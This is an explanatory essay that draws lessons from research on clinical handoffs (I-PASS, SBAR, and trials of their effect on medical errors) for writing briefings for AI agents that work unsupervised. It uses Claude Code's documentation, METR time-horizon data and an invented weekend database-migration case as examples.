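# Lessons from clinical handoffs for briefing AI agents before unsupervised work

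## What a clinical handoff and an agent briefing each transfer

In a clinical handoff, one clinician gives a patient's care to another for a night, a weekend or the rest of a hospital stay. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) defines it as a transfer of information "along with authority and responsibility" that includes a chance to ask questions, clarify and confirm. Some hospitals call it a handover or sign-out. The clinician who gives up the work is the sender, and the one who takes it over is the receiver.

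Researchers have studied for decades what clinicians leave out of handoffs and which omissions hurt patients. Their findings may also help people brief AI agents, which are now left to work alone for hours. An agent is a language model that pursues a task through many steps, using tools such as files, code and web services. Its briefing is everything it receives about one task before it starts to work alone. Whoever writes the briefing is in much the same position as a doctor going home in the evening, who leaves a colleague to act on the handoff overnight and may not discover a forgotten fact until morning.

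### A change of shift

In a typical teaching hospital, the doctor who has looked after the ward all day hands over in the early evening to the doctor who will cover it until morning. The day doctor has written a list of each patient's diagnosis, treatment and unfinished jobs, and talks through it while both doctors follow along on paper or on a screen. The night doctor has usually not met these patients. The day doctor then goes home, and the nurses call the night doctor, who decides what to do. A senior physician is still responsible for each case and the full chart is still available, but the night doctor makes the first decisions overnight, knowing each patient from half a page of notes and a minute's talk.

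Clinical handoffs used to convey less. In *Whoever Holds the Context Writes the Note*, the internist Doug Fullington recalls that in the mid-1990s a handoff consisted of an index card and, when the list ran long, thirty seconds per patient. The intern taking over might have 40 patients to cover and had examined none of them. Handoffs are also sometimes interrupted. One staff member in *Adapting the I-PASS Handoff Program for Emergency Department Inter-Shift Handoffs* complained that nurses constantly interrupted the sign-out, "and then things get missed".

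According to Harvard Medical School, pediatricians Christopher Landrigan and Amy Starmer noticed that residents (doctors training in a specialty) learned fixed templates for taking a patient's history and presenting a case on daily rounds, but almost none for a change of shift. Their answer was I-PASS, a handoff format with five elements that staff use in speech and in writing. In a trial at nine hospitals, preventable adverse events (harm to a patient from a medical error) fell by 30 percent. The example lines below concern an invented patient.

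| Element | What it covers | Example line |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Illness severity | How sick the patient is | "She's stable for now, but I'd keep an eye on her tonight." |
| Patient summary | Who she is, why she came in, treatment so far | "Sixty-eight, came in yesterday with pneumonia, on intravenous antibiotics and two litres of oxygen." |
| Action list | Jobs for the coming shift | "Her potassium result comes back at ten. Please check it and treat it if it's low." |
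| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What may happen, and what to do then | "If she needs more than four litres, get a chest X-ray and call intensive care." |
| Synthesis by receiver | The receiver's own restatement | "So, pneumonia, could get worse. Potassium at ten, and I call intensive care above four litres." |

The potassium check will certainly be needed, but the call to intensive care may not be. The call is therefore a contingency plan, an instruction of the form "if this occurs, do that". In the last element the receiver speaks, so the day doctor can hear whether anything was missed or misunderstood. *One chance to get it right*, a report from a hospital that worked on handovers for dying patients, describes the purpose of the whole format as a "shared mental model" among everyone who looks after the patient. The emergency staff worried about the time this takes, and wanted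 the receiver to wait until the end of the whole list and then be very brief.

SBAR is a shorter format for a single message: situation, background, assessment, recommendation. Suppose the same woman gets worse at two in the morning and her nurse phones the night doctor. The nurse gives the situation (she now needs five litres of oxygen and is breathing fast), the background (admitted with pneumonia, on antibiotics since yesterday), an assessment (she seems to be tiring) and a recommendation or request (please come within ten minutes). AHRQ's wording of the last part covers both what the caller wants and by when. The 2026 review *Emergency Department to Inpatient Care Transition* notes that the case for SBAR is strongest for phone calls. SBAR can be used for a handoff, but it is better suited to getting someone to act. It has no slot for contingency plans or the receiver's reply, and after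 a call like this one the nurse is still responsible for the patient.

In a read-back, the receiver repeats or restates the message so that the sender can correct it. In the full loop, which AHRQ calls a check-back, the sender gives the message, the receiver accepts it and confirms its content, and the sender verifies that the receiver got it right. If a doctor orders 20 units of a drug over the phone and the nurse answers "twenty, two-zero", the doctor still has to confirm that the number is correct. I-PASS applies the same idea to a whole patient, where repeating everything word for word would be useless and the receiver has to pick out what matters.

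### What reaches an agent

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, is a convenient example because its public documentation is detailed. A system prompt is in place before the user types anything. Anthropic's *Explore the context window* describes it as core instructions for behaviour, tool use and reply format, and the user never sees it. Next comes the standing context file, usually named CLAUDE.md or AGENTS.md, which contains lasting instructions that the agent reads at the start of every session. Anthropic recommends it for project conventions and "always do X" rules, such as running the tests before saving a change to the shared code. The task prompt, the message in which a person describes the job, comes last.

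Much of what the agent will need is in none of these, so it has to open files, search and run commands to find it. Everything it finds goes into the same context window, the limited amount of text that a model can take into account at one time. Developers measure the window in tokens, which are fragments of words, and Anthropic says its recent models can hold a million of them. That is equivalent to several long novels, but an agent that reads log files and program code all night can still use it up. The software then replaces the agent's earlier history with a summary, a process called compaction, which loses some detail.

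Fullington likens compaction to a discharge summary written by someone who never met the patient. The comparison is a little unfair, since the model that writes the summary has access to the history. But it can't determine which details the next hours of work will require, and Anthropic itself refers to what the automatic pass "guesses is important".

An agent can also pass work on to a helper agent, which Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code* describes as an isolated copy of the model that takes a task, does it, and returns only the result. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, an ordinary helper starts with a nearly empty context. It sees none of the conversation so far and none of the files the main agent has read, but it does get its own system prompt, a delegation message from the main agent and, in most cases, the standing context files. Two built-in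 research helpers skip those files to save time and money. A fork, by contrast, inherits the entire conversation. By default, helpers can start helpers of their own, down to three layers. One person's briefing may therefore lead to several more handoffs within the same night, each with a language model as the sender.

### How much work rides on one briefing

METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures their abilities by the length of task a model completes in half of attempts, counted in the time a skilled human needs. It calls this the model's time horizon. In March 2025 the time horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The tasks are largely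 software work.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this number describes the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can go unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a task that takes a person 27 hours may take an agent only an evening or so. The hours are less certain than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis assuming more uncertainty about how long humans take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variant, but a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 up or down. Even at the low end of that range, a single briefing can now cover more than a full day of skilled human work.

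For anyone who writes briefings, the way METR designs its tasks matters more than the exact time horizon. Its page on time horizons describes the tasks as self-contained and well-specified, with clear criteria for success, so each one in effect comes with a complete briefing. METR points out that most real work draws on earlier conversations, tacit knowledge and familiarity with a code base, and it compares its results to what a new hire or a freelancer could do. The time horizon therefore shows what agents can do with a complete briefing, but not how much worse they do with a thin one.

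Company figures look lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how its agents speed up the company's own research. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the agents finished 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks without human help. The two measurements differ too much to compare directly, but dependence on a team's unwritten knowledge may explain part of the gap.

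### An invented case: the weekend migration

In this invented example, a company is moving its customer records from an old database to a new one. At 6 p.m. on Friday, the engineer in charge gives the job to an agent, which has until 8 a.m. on Monday, when the sales staff log in. For each of the forty tables, the agent has to copy the rows, check that the copy matches, and delete the original so that the company can switch off the old server. Its credentials allow all three steps on every table.

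One of the forty tables, which contains customer complaints, is under legal hold, an instruction to keep records exactly as they are because a lawsuit may need them as evidence. Nobody may move, change or delete the table until the legal department, which does not work at weekends, clears it in writing. The hold is a blocker, an unmet condition that forbids an action until someone resolves it. The engineer knows about the hold from an email, but neither database records it, so the complaints table looks to the agent like the other thirty-nine.

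If the engineer mentions the hold in the task prompt, the agent receives this information. Suppose the agent then delegates ten tables, including the complaints table, to an ordinary helper. The helper receives the information only if the agent repeats it in the delegation message or the engineer also put it in a standing context file that the helper loads.

### Where the comparison could break down

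Two doctors can be brief with each other because they share the same training. A night doctor who hears "Keep an eye on her" knows to check on the patient without being asked and to worry about a fast pulse. A language model also has broad general knowledge, and may well be able to explain a legal hold better than the engineer can. But it lacks local knowledge, such as which table and lawsuit are involved and whose signature is needed. A doctor on the first night in a new hospital has similar gaps, so the comparison holds if the sender has that doctor in mind rather than a colleague of ten years.

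A more serious difference is that a night doctor in doubt can phone the day doctor at home or wake the senior physician. The doctor can also go to the bed and look, and an agent can likewise query the database, but in the migration case no query will reveal the hold. The agent can also stop and ask. In Claude Code, a background helper that needs permission for an action raises the request in the main session for someone to approve or refuse, but on a Saturday night that person is asleep. A briefing for unsupervised work therefore often has to include details that a clinical handoff could omit because one phone call would supply them.

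AHRQ defines a handoff as a transfer of authority and responsibility along with information. A doctor who accepts a patient becomes accountable for what happens next, with a reputation and a licence at risk. An agent takes on the work and, through its permissions, some authority to act, but it has no reputation or licence to lose, and the engineer and the company remain answerable if it destroys a database table. Claude Code's rules for helpers reflect this. A message from another agent never counts as the user's approval, and a helper's report comes back under a header stating that approvals claimed inside it carry no authority from the user. Accountability also gives a doctor a personal reason to phone when something feels wrong. People need to test whether a given model has learned comparable caution in training, rather than assume it from the clinical case.

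A night doctor who covered the ward on Tuesday remembers some of that shift on Wednesday, while a new agent session starts with no memory of Tuesday's work unless someone wrote it down or the software saved it. Within a session, though, an agent has the exact wording of its instructions in view for hours, which no doctor does, until compaction replaces it with a summary. Claude Code can also resume a finished helper with its full history, as if the day doctor could return at midnight remembering every detail.

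The remaining difference is reading speed, which weakens the case for making an agent's briefing as short as a clinical handoff. A doctor with 40 patients can't read 40 charts before the first call, so a good handoff has to be short. An agent can read a long record quickly. A fork, which inherits everything, even costs less than a fresh helper when the task needs the same background, because it reuses text the system has already processed. Long records still have drawbacks. Anthropic advises users to clear old conversation between unrelated tasks, since it crowds out the files needed next and adds to the cost of every message. The engineer could give the agent a whole mailbox to read on Friday evening. It would include the email about the legal hold among several thousand others, but the agent would have no indication that this one governs what it may delete.

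## How far standardized handoffs reduce medical errors

A hospital briefing format is worth borrowing only if it protects patients. Most of the evidence that I-PASS protects them comes from *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program*, a study Starmer (2014) led at nine pediatric training hospitals in the United States and Canada. Later studies have been less encouraging, especially those with stricter designs.

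### The nine-hospital study

Each hospital recorded errors for six months under its old routine, spent six months introducing I-PASS, and then recorded errors for another six months at the same time of year. None had a standardized handoff programme at the start. The hospitals joined in three waves between January 2011 and May 2013, and the study covered 10,740 admissions, about half before the change and half after.

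The researchers searched for errors rather than waiting for staff to report them. At each hospital, a research nurse read every record and order on the ward five days a week, checked formal incident reports, and collected further reports from the ward nurses. Residents answered a survey about errors after their shifts. Two physicians classified each suspected incident as harm from medical care, a harmless error, or no error, and judged whether any harm was preventable. They did not know whether an incident happened before or after the change. They agreed on only about 70 percent of incidents before discussing the rest.

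Medical errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, a drop of 23 percent. Preventable adverse events fell from 4.7 to 3.3 per 100 admissions, a drop of 30 percent. The spoken handoff took 2.5 minutes per patient, compared with 2.4 before, and residents spent as much time with patients and families as before.

In absolute terms the effect looks smaller:

- Errors: 24.5 − 18.8 = 5.7 fewer per 100 admissions, so hospitals prevented one error for about every 18 admissions (100 ÷ 5.7).
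- Preventable adverse events: 4.7 − 3.3 = 1.4 fewer per 100 admissions, or one for about every 70 admissions.

Patients stayed about five days on average. If doctors handed each of them over twice a day, the tool prevented about one error per 180 handoffs and one injury per about 700. No doctor could tell from personal experience whether a tool with an effect of that size was working.

Results also differed widely between hospitals, which the average doesn't show. In the table, the P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if nothing had really changed.

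| Hospital | Errors per 100 admissions, before | After | Relative change | P value |
| :- | -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 1 | 54.0 | 29.8 | −45% | <0.001 |
| 2 | 25.9 | 15.7 | −39% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 56.3 | 39.8 | −29% | <0.001 |
| 4 | 16.2 | 9.5 | −41% | 0.003 |
| 5 | 22.1 | 26.0 | +18% | 0.08 |
| 6 | 14.4 | 10.3 | −28% | 0.01 |
| 7 | 19.0 | 20.2 | +6% | 0.67 |
| 8 | 20.8 | 16.6 | −20% | 0.20 |
| 9 | 10.8 | 7.9 | −27% | 0.05 |

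Starmer reports statistically significant reductions in errors at six of the nine hospitals. Errors rose at hospitals 5 and 7 and fell at hospital 8, but chance could explain all three changes.

Hospitals 1 and 3 had by far the highest error rates at the start, and much of the overall result comes from them. The other seven together went from 17.3 to 15.1 errors per 100 admissions, a drop of 13 percent, compared with 23 percent across all nine. Leaving out the two worst hospitals slants the comparison, since they had the most room to improve. But unusually high rates also tend to fall on their own when measured again, and a before-and-after comparison can't separate that from an improvement due to standardized handoffs.

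Handoffs improved at all nine hospitals, but errors did not fall significantly at three of them. Starmer suggests that some hospitals may have introduced the programme unevenly or detected errors differently, or that individual hospitals may have had too few admissions to show an improvement.

The decline was uneven across types of error. Diagnostic errors dropped from 3.3 to 2.1 per 100 admissions, which fits with night doctors understanding each case better. Medication errors, about half of the total at the start, hardly changed (12.0 to 11.1), and there was no significant change in procedural errors, falls or hospital infections. Errors in taking a history or examining a patient fell from 43 to zero, and the catch-all category of "other and multifactorial" errors more than halved. Those two categories account for nearly half of the drop in the raw count. It would be surprising if better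 handoffs eliminated history and examination errors across nine hospitals, so part of the change may come from what the nurses recorded or how the reviewers classified it.

Starmer acknowledges that the design cannot prove that the programme caused the improvement. The study had no comparison hospitals that carried on without I-PASS, so its results could include the effects of anything else that made these wards safer between 2011 and 2013. The research nurses also knew which period they were in, so they might have searched less carefully for errors after the programme began. But a less careful search should also have lowered the rate of harm that nobody could have prevented, and that rate stayed almost level, at 3.0 and then 2.8 events per 100 admissions. This doesn't rule out the effects of other safety measures that the hospitals may have started in the same months.

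### Thirty-two hospitals, with residents reporting the harm

Starmer, Spector and colleagues (2023) took the programme beyond academic pediatrics in *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments*, a larger study of 32 hospitals, 12 of them community hospitals, that included both adult and pediatric wards. Outside teams coached each hospital for 18 months. The share of spoken handoffs that contained all five elements rose from 20 to 66 percent, and the share of written ones from 10 to 74 percent. Residents reported 47 percent fewer harmful events related to handoffs, with major events falling from 1.7 to 0.9 per person-year and minor ones from 17.5 to 9.3.

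The two studies measured different kinds of harm, so 47 percent does not show an improvement on the earlier 30 percent. In the nine-hospital study, reviewers counted all the preventable harm they could find on the ward, whatever its cause. In the larger study, residents reported harm that they connected with a handoff. Poor handoffs are one of many sources of harm, so halving the harm they cause would reduce the total by much less than half.

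Self-report has other weaknesses. The residents answered the survey from memory at the end of a rotation, after months of training and coaching in the handoff format it was in effect evaluating. ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022) reports a response rate of 58.6 percent and notes that the people who reported events or scored handoffs knew whether the programme had started. This knowledge could have biased the results in either direction, and the survey can't show which effect was stronger. A resident trained to watch for failed handoffs may notice more of them, while another may assume the problem is solved or give the answer the coaches want.

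The study also compared each hospital with its own past rather than with a concurrent control, a group of hospitals that went without the programme over the same months. This matters more here than in the first study because the work took place from 2015 to 2017. By then the nine-hospital results were public and the US accreditation body for residency programmes already required formal teaching on handoffs, so wards without a coach would probably have improved somewhat as well.

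### Better handoffs without less harm

*Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention* (Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues, 2022) describes a lighter version that surgeons tried at two large trauma centres. They built a template for orthopaedic patients into the electronic record, announced it by email and sent reminders. They scored 705 written handoffs from before the change up to 18 months after it, and eight of nine quality elements improved. Rates of readmission, urinary infection, blood clots, wound infection and delirium did not differ significantly between 1,012 patients admitted before the change and 972 admitted six months after it.

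Stenquist and colleagues give several possible reasons. Their study had fewer than 2,000 patients, while the nine-hospital study had more than 10,000. Readmission depends on many things besides the handoff, and the programme may have been too limited. They could not afford research nurses to look for errors. They also point out that their scoring method, taken from the nine-hospital study, checks whether an element is present, not whether it is accurate. A handoff that names the wrong antibiotic can therefore score as well as a correct one.

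Randomized trials offer a stricter test, but few exist. For *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions*, McCarthy, Motala and colleagues (2025) searched a decade of research and found two randomized trials of I-PASS, neither with a significant effect on clinical outcomes. Both were stepped-wedge trials in intensive care.

In a stepped-wedge trial, all the wards begin without the programme, and at fixed intervals one or more of them, in random order, start using it until all have it. The design is named for the staircase this makes on a chart with months across the top and wards down the side. Midway through, some wards have the programme and others do not, so analysts can allow for influences that affect all of them, such as a bad flu season. Hospitals like the design because every ward gets the programme. But the months with the programme come later, on average,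 than the months without it, so the result depends on how well the analysis handles change over time. Staff who are still waiting may also hear about the programme and improve their handoffs early.

One of the two trials ran in six pediatric intensive care units in Argentina from July 2018 to May 2019. All six worked as before for the first three months, then started I-PASS at randomly assigned monthly dates and used it for at least four months. They received a Spanish version of nearly the whole programme, including a workshop, role play, observation with feedback, and posters. Staff then included every element of the format more often. Reviewers checked 1,465 patient records for signs of harm and found 60.4 preventable adverse events per 1,000 hospital days both with and without I-PASS.

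The two rates match to the decimal by coincidence. The 95 percent confidence interval for their ratio runs from 0.74 to 1.34, so the trial is compatible with anything from a quarter less harm to a third more. A 30 percent reduction, as in the nine-hospital study, lies just outside that range. The reviewers came from the same units and knew when I-PASS had started. If this biased them, it probably did so in the programme's favour.

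*Effect of standardized handoff curriculum on improved clinician preparedness* (Parent, LaGrone and Albirair, 2018) reports the other trial, which tested a local version called UW-IPASS in eight American intensive care units. The trial covered 1,488 handoffs, according to *Standardized handoff improves ICU provider preparedness, reduces early morning order entry* in Becker's Hospital Review. Clinicians felt that a poor handoff had left them unprepared in 35 of 343 cases under the old routine (10.2 percent) and in 53 of 740 under the new one (7.2 percent). Patients did not leave intensive care sooner or spend less time on a ventilator, and doctors had to put breathing tubes back in about as often under both routines.

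Supporters of I-PASS have reasonable replies to these results. Intensive care staff watch their patients closely all night, so they may catch an omission that would go unnoticed on an ordinary ward. Length of stay and death are also insensitive measures, because most communication errors change neither. And by 2018 many hospitals had heard of structured handoffs, so the new routine differed less from the old one. If true, these points explain how the trials could have missed a benefit, but they aren't evidence that there was one.

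### What the systematic reviews conclude

McCarthy and colleagues searched for evidence on 12 handoff formats for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality's *Making Healthcare Safer IV*, a continuing survey of safety practices. Only I-PASS and SBAR had more than one study that measured patient outcomes. The reviewers did not pool the results into an average effect because most of the studies were observational and the randomized trials measured outcomes as different as preventable harm and death within 30 days.

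McCarthy and colleagues rate the certainty that I-PASS reduces errors and adverse events as moderate. They raised it one level from low, the starting point for before-and-after studies, because the theory behind I-PASS is strong, similar measures work in fields such as air travel, and the studies describe their settings and methods well. The upgrade is therefore based more on plausibility than on further evidence that fewer patients were harmed. McCarthy and colleagues also note that the favourable outcome data come almost entirely from the people who developed I-PASS, and that stricter studies elsewhere more often found no benefit.

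The evidence for SBAR has been rated as low certainty, based largely on a 2018 review by Müller and colleagues of 11 studies, mostly of nurses. Five studies found statistically significant improvements in patient outcomes, and four others described improvements without showing that they were statistically significant. Five of the 11 studies used SBAR specifically for handoffs, and four of those reported safer care. But Müller and colleagues considered the evidence weak, and the outcomes ranged from falls to deaths to loosely defined "adverse patient events".

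Staff who learn SBAR may not use it. The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality describes a 2021 review by Lo and colleagues of how closely staff followed the format after training in 28 controlled studies. Large improvements occurred only in classrooms, while those on the wards were small to moderate. Ten of the studies also measured patient outcomes, but none of those ten checked whether staff had followed the format or communicated more clearly. If outcomes did not improve, there was no way to tell whether SBAR had failed or staff had not used it.

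Newer studies add little to the evidence. *Implementation of a PEWS-integrated electronic SBAR handover model for pediatric inpatients* describes a hospital that combined SBAR with early-warning scores and automatic extraction of patient data. Handover errors and nursing adverse events were less common afterwards, but the study was not randomized and compared two separate periods. Osman Ahmed, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of the I-PASS Handover Framework in an Internal Medicine Unit*, observed 105 handoffs at a teaching hospital in Khartoum. After two weeks of short daily lessons, the share of handoffs that mentioned illness severity rose from 40 to 86 percent. The researchers did not measure errors or harm, and they say their audit cannot show whether patients were safer.

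Standardized formats can also have negative effects. An older meta-analysis, *Meta analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2016), combined 36 articles, all of them before-and-after comparisons in working hospitals. *Patient handoff protocols*, a news summary of such an analysis, reports benefits for patients but also 34 negative effects, 12 of which were errors from missing information. The researchers warned that staff may leave out valuable information that the protocol doesn't require. Similarly, the engineer in the weekend migration could fail to mention a legal hold if the template had no place for it.

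### Whether a handoff is harmful in itself

If every transfer of care loses something, having fewer transfers might be the safest policy, whatever format staff use. Surgery is a good place to test this because an anaesthetist can either stay for the whole operation or hand over to a colleague partway through.

In 2018, Jones and colleagues published an observational study of 313,066 adults who had major operations, and it made handovers between anaesthetists during surgery look dangerous. According to Becker's ASC Review's *Anesthesia care handover during surgery linked to worse outcomes*, 44 percent of patients died, returned to hospital or had a major complication within 30 days when their anaesthetist handed over completely, compared with 29 percent when there was no handover.

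Nobody assigned the handovers at random, so they may not have caused the gap of 15 percentage points. A complication prolongs an operation, which makes it more likely to outlast the anaesthetist's shift. The same complication can therefore lead to both a handover and a bad outcome. Researchers can adjust for such differences between patients only if the differences are in their data. According to ESAIC, the European anaesthesiology society, earlier studies were all retrospective and contradicted one another.

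*Effect of Intraoperative Handovers of Anesthesia Care on Mortality* (Meersch-Dini et al., 2022) reports the results of HandiCAP, a randomized trial. The trial enrolled adults with serious existing illness who were due for major surgery of at least two hours, and a central system assigned half of them to a handover of anesthesia care and half to none (Rethinking Clinical Trials). The groups did not differ in a combined measure of death, readmission and serious complications within 30 days, according to the medical research digest Links Medicus (2022).

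Sicker patients and harder operations probably explain much of the earlier gap. Critical information may still get lost in a handover, but the researchers noted that the benefit of bringing in a rested doctor could have offset that harm. Taking over is also easier in an operating theatre, where the patient is in full view, the monitors are running and the surgeon, who has been there all along, can answer questions. The night doctor on a ward has fewer such supports, and an agent working through a weekend may have none. The trial therefore removes one argument against handovers in general, but it provides little evidence that poor handovers are safe.

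### The bundle problem

Even if I-PASS caused the whole improvement in the nine-hospital study, the program included much more than five headings. Residents attended a two-hour workshop, part of it on general teamwork, and a one-hour session of role play and simulation, and they had a computer module to study on their own. Senior doctors learned how to teach handoffs, then watched residents give them and offered feedback. The hospitals put up posters with a logo and built the format into their written handoff documents. Each hospital introduced all of this within a single six-month period. Starmer acknowledges that the study cannot show which parts were essential, and the larger study also added coaching.

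An earlier trial by the same group suggests that the exact headings may not matter very much. Before devising I-PASS, the researchers tested another mnemonic, SIGNOUT?, at a single hospital, along with training, a quiet room and a joint handoff for the whole team. McCarthy and colleagues report that errors fell from 33.8 to 18.3 per 100 admissions, or by 46 percent, twice the relative drop the group later found with I-PASS. The study was small and lacked a control group, so the comparison is loose. Still, it is hard to argue from these two studies that the five particular elements of I-PASS caused the reduction in errors.

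Some hospitals have introduced the I-PASS format with little of the rest of the programme. *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* (Kapuria, Hanna and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of experienced hospital doctors who could not manage the full programme and chose the mnemonic, a template in the electronic record and a chat message. In a survey, 79 percent said they were satisfied with shift handoffs, but they used the template only 45 percent of the time and stopped using it when the pilot ended. In interviews, doctors explained that they had to fill in the template for every patient, including the stable ones, and that much of its content was already in the chart. Day doctors also suspected that the night staff did not read what they wrote. One said that any process would need someone to follow up and tell people they had to do it.

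A German trial came closer than most to testing a format by itself. Doctors in seven intensive care wards used a checklist on a small tablet at each change of shift. In some periods the checklist was an extended form of SBAR with read-back and risks, and in others it was a decoy with items such as vaccination and insurance status. The doctors therefore had the new device and knew they were being studied in both conditions. Across 1,038 admissions, McCarthy and colleagues report no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or returns to intensive care. However, the doctors had received only brief instructions on the tablets, and these outcomes might be too blunt to show a real benefit. The trial also didn't test the checklist's fields separately, so it can't show whether contingency plans matter more than a patient summary.

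The template is the easiest part of I-PASS to copy for AI agents, but hospitals have the least evidence for the template on its own. Some other parts of the programme, such as the posters promoting it, would be pointless for an agent. But much of the training was for the people giving handoffs, and people still often write the briefings for agents. In the nine-hospital study, senior doctors listened to residents' handoffs and pointed out what the residents had missed. An engineer who briefs an agent on Friday evening usually gets that kind of feedback only on Monday, if at all.

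The effect of a single handoff field, such as the contingency plan, is easier to measure with agents than in hospitals. A company can give an agent the same practice task many times and include the contingency plan in only half of the briefings. A hospital would need wards that differed only in that field, and a very large number of patients, because even the full programme prevented only one error per 18 admissions.

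## Choosing what the briefing must contain

Hospital trials have not been able to separate the effect of one handoff field from another's, but researchers have asked doctors coming off night shifts what information they lacked.

### Omissions that caused trouble at night

Arora, Johnson and colleagues (2005), in *Communication failures in patient sign-out and suggestions for improvement*, interviewed 26 first-year doctors in Chicago the day after a night of cover. They asked whether a poor sign-out had caused anything to go wrong, or nearly go wrong, and then asked for the worst such event of the past year. The doctors described 25 recent incidents and 21 worst events.

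Senders most often left out an active medical problem. They also left out medications and other treatments, and pending tests or consultations. One night doctor took more than six calls about a patient whose blood pressure was often above 200, and learned only from the chart that this had been going on for two days. The next day, the day doctor complained that the night doctor had not mentioned the high blood pressure or the intravenous drug it required when handing the patient back.

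In five of the worst events, staff resuscitated a patient who had a do-not-resuscitate order, because the written sign-out did not mention the order. This is the closest clinical parallel to the legal hold in the weekend migration. Both instructions forbid what anyone would otherwise do, and examining the patient or the table would not reveal them.

In 21 of the 25 recent incidents, the poor sign-out left the doctor unsure what to do. A doctor who is unsure knows to look for more information, and many of these doctors read the chart, questioned the patient or tracked down a colleague. But a doctor who doesn't know the patient has a do-not-resuscitate order has good reason to start resuscitation at once, since a delay could kill a patient who wants to be revived.

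The interviews can't show how often sign-outs fail, because they covered only failures that people at one hospital remembered. AHRQ PSNet's *Consequences of inadequate sign-out for patient care* (2011) summarizes a 2008 study led by Horwitz in which doctors had trouble making decisions at night when they had no overall picture of the patient.

Another way to choose the content is to look at what people ask the covering doctor. Becker's Hospital Review describes a study of nearly 100 patients whose care passed between hospitalists, doctors who specialize in treating hospital patients. About 45 percent of the questions concerned medications, 21 percent the plan of care and 21 percent a change in the patient's condition. The covering doctors used the sign-out for 74 percent of the questions, but it was enough by itself for only 30 percent. The sign-out doesn't necessarily have to answer every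 question, since a doctor can look up a dose in the chart, but the plan is harder to look up if the day doctor never wrote it down.

In *Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic*, Huber, Moyano and Blondon (2024) examined what doctors leave out when nobody has taught them a handoff format. In a simulated Friday evening at a Geneva hospital, 30 doctors each took over four patients, answered calls from nurses, and then handed six patients to a colleague. Three senior doctors had agreed in advance on what each handoff should contain. The participants conveyed only 52 percent of that content, and 37 percent of what they said was on the senior doctors' list.

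Nearly three quarters of the information was patient summary. Actions made up 14 percent, anticipated problems 7 percent and severity 6 percent. Fifty-four percent of the sign-outs listed no anticipated problems. However, the experts' own list included no anticipated problems for three of the eight cases and nothing about severity for four, so some of these gaps may have been reasonable.

The missing actions are more worrying. One patient had a rash that looked like an allergic reaction, and none of the participants thought of stopping the ibuprofen. Another was receiving a beta-blocker by mistake, and only one participant suggested withholding the next dose. A template can't supply an action the sender hasn't thought of, although an empty line headed "actions" might prompt the sender to think of one.

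The senior half of the group had on average 6.5 more years of practice than the residents, but their sign-outs were no more complete. In *Exploring a weak link in hospital care handoffs and signouts*, Arora told Today's Hospitalist that even a simple form can keep critical information from being left out, and that experienced doctors need one too because they also have difficult days.

### Why severity comes first

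I-PASS begins with severity so that the receiver knows from the first words how closely to listen. Doctors don't naturally do this. In Geneva, 97 percent of sign-outs opened with the patient summary, and about half of them got to severity only at the end. Only one of the 30 doctors opened with severity for more than one patient.

The order of patients on the list also matters. The University Record's *Saving lives could start at hospital shift change* describes a study in which Michael Cohen of the University of Michigan and colleagues analysed videos of experienced intensive care physicians in Ontario. The physicians spent about two and a half minutes per patient, but steadily less as they went down the list. With a typical list of 11 patients, they spent at least 50 percent longer on the first than on the last.

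In a study of 262 handoff discussions over 23 sessions, doctors followed a list ordered by room number. HealthDay reported that the order was unrelated to how sick or complicated the patients were. Cohen called this the "portfolio effect" in KFF Health News' *Hospital Shift Changes A Dangerous Time For Patients*. People spend too long on the early cases, and because the total time is limited, the late ones get whatever remains. Cohen suggested that the departing doctor start by picking out the cases that need the most time.

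The study measured minutes, not harm, so it doesn't show that patients at the bottom of the list did worse. It also looked at the order of patients, whereas I-PASS orders the facts about one patient, starting with illness severity. But in both cases, putting the most important item first means the sender covers it before running out of time or patience.

An engineer writing a long list of tables for an agent may get bored partway through, even though the agent reading it won't. If the engineer describes forty tables in the order the database displays them, the notes will probably get shorter towards the end, even if the table that matters is there.

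### What agents lose when a task description is thin

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) tested how much an agent depends on the details in real software issues, which are users' reports of faults or requests for changes. They sorted the information in each issue into six categories: error information, expected behaviour, implementation details, external references, steps to reproduce the fault, and software version or environment. They then had a language model rewrite the issues, leaving out one to three categories at random. They gave 700 of these incomplete issues to a coding agent and counted a repair as successful if it passed all the project's tests.

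The agent solved 43.8 percent of the complete issues and 23.7 percent of the incomplete ones. Leaving out information that somebody had originally written down therefore cut its success rate by nearly half.

To find out which category mattered most, Vijayvargiya and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicts success from the categories present. They then calculated each category's Shapley value, which is the average change in the prediction when that category is added to different combinations of the others. Error information had the highest value (0.183), followed by implementation details (0.098), expected behaviour (0.057) and external references (0.036).

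The confidence intervals overlap, so the order is only a tendency. The values measure how strongly a category sways the prediction in either direction, not how many more issues the agent would solve with it. The result is still plausible, because an error message often names the file and line where a program failed, which spares the agent a search. But the result may be specific to repair work. The migration has no error message to report unless somebody has already tried it and failed, in which case the message from that attempt belongs in the briefing.

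Letting the agent ask questions recovered much of the loss, but additional questions soon stopped helping. In a further test on 250 incomplete issues, the agent solved 22.4 percent without asking anything, compared with 41.6 percent when the issues were complete. It solved 35.6 percent when GPT-5 first asked a simulated user an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8 percent when a small model trained to choose its questions well asked an average of 3.0.

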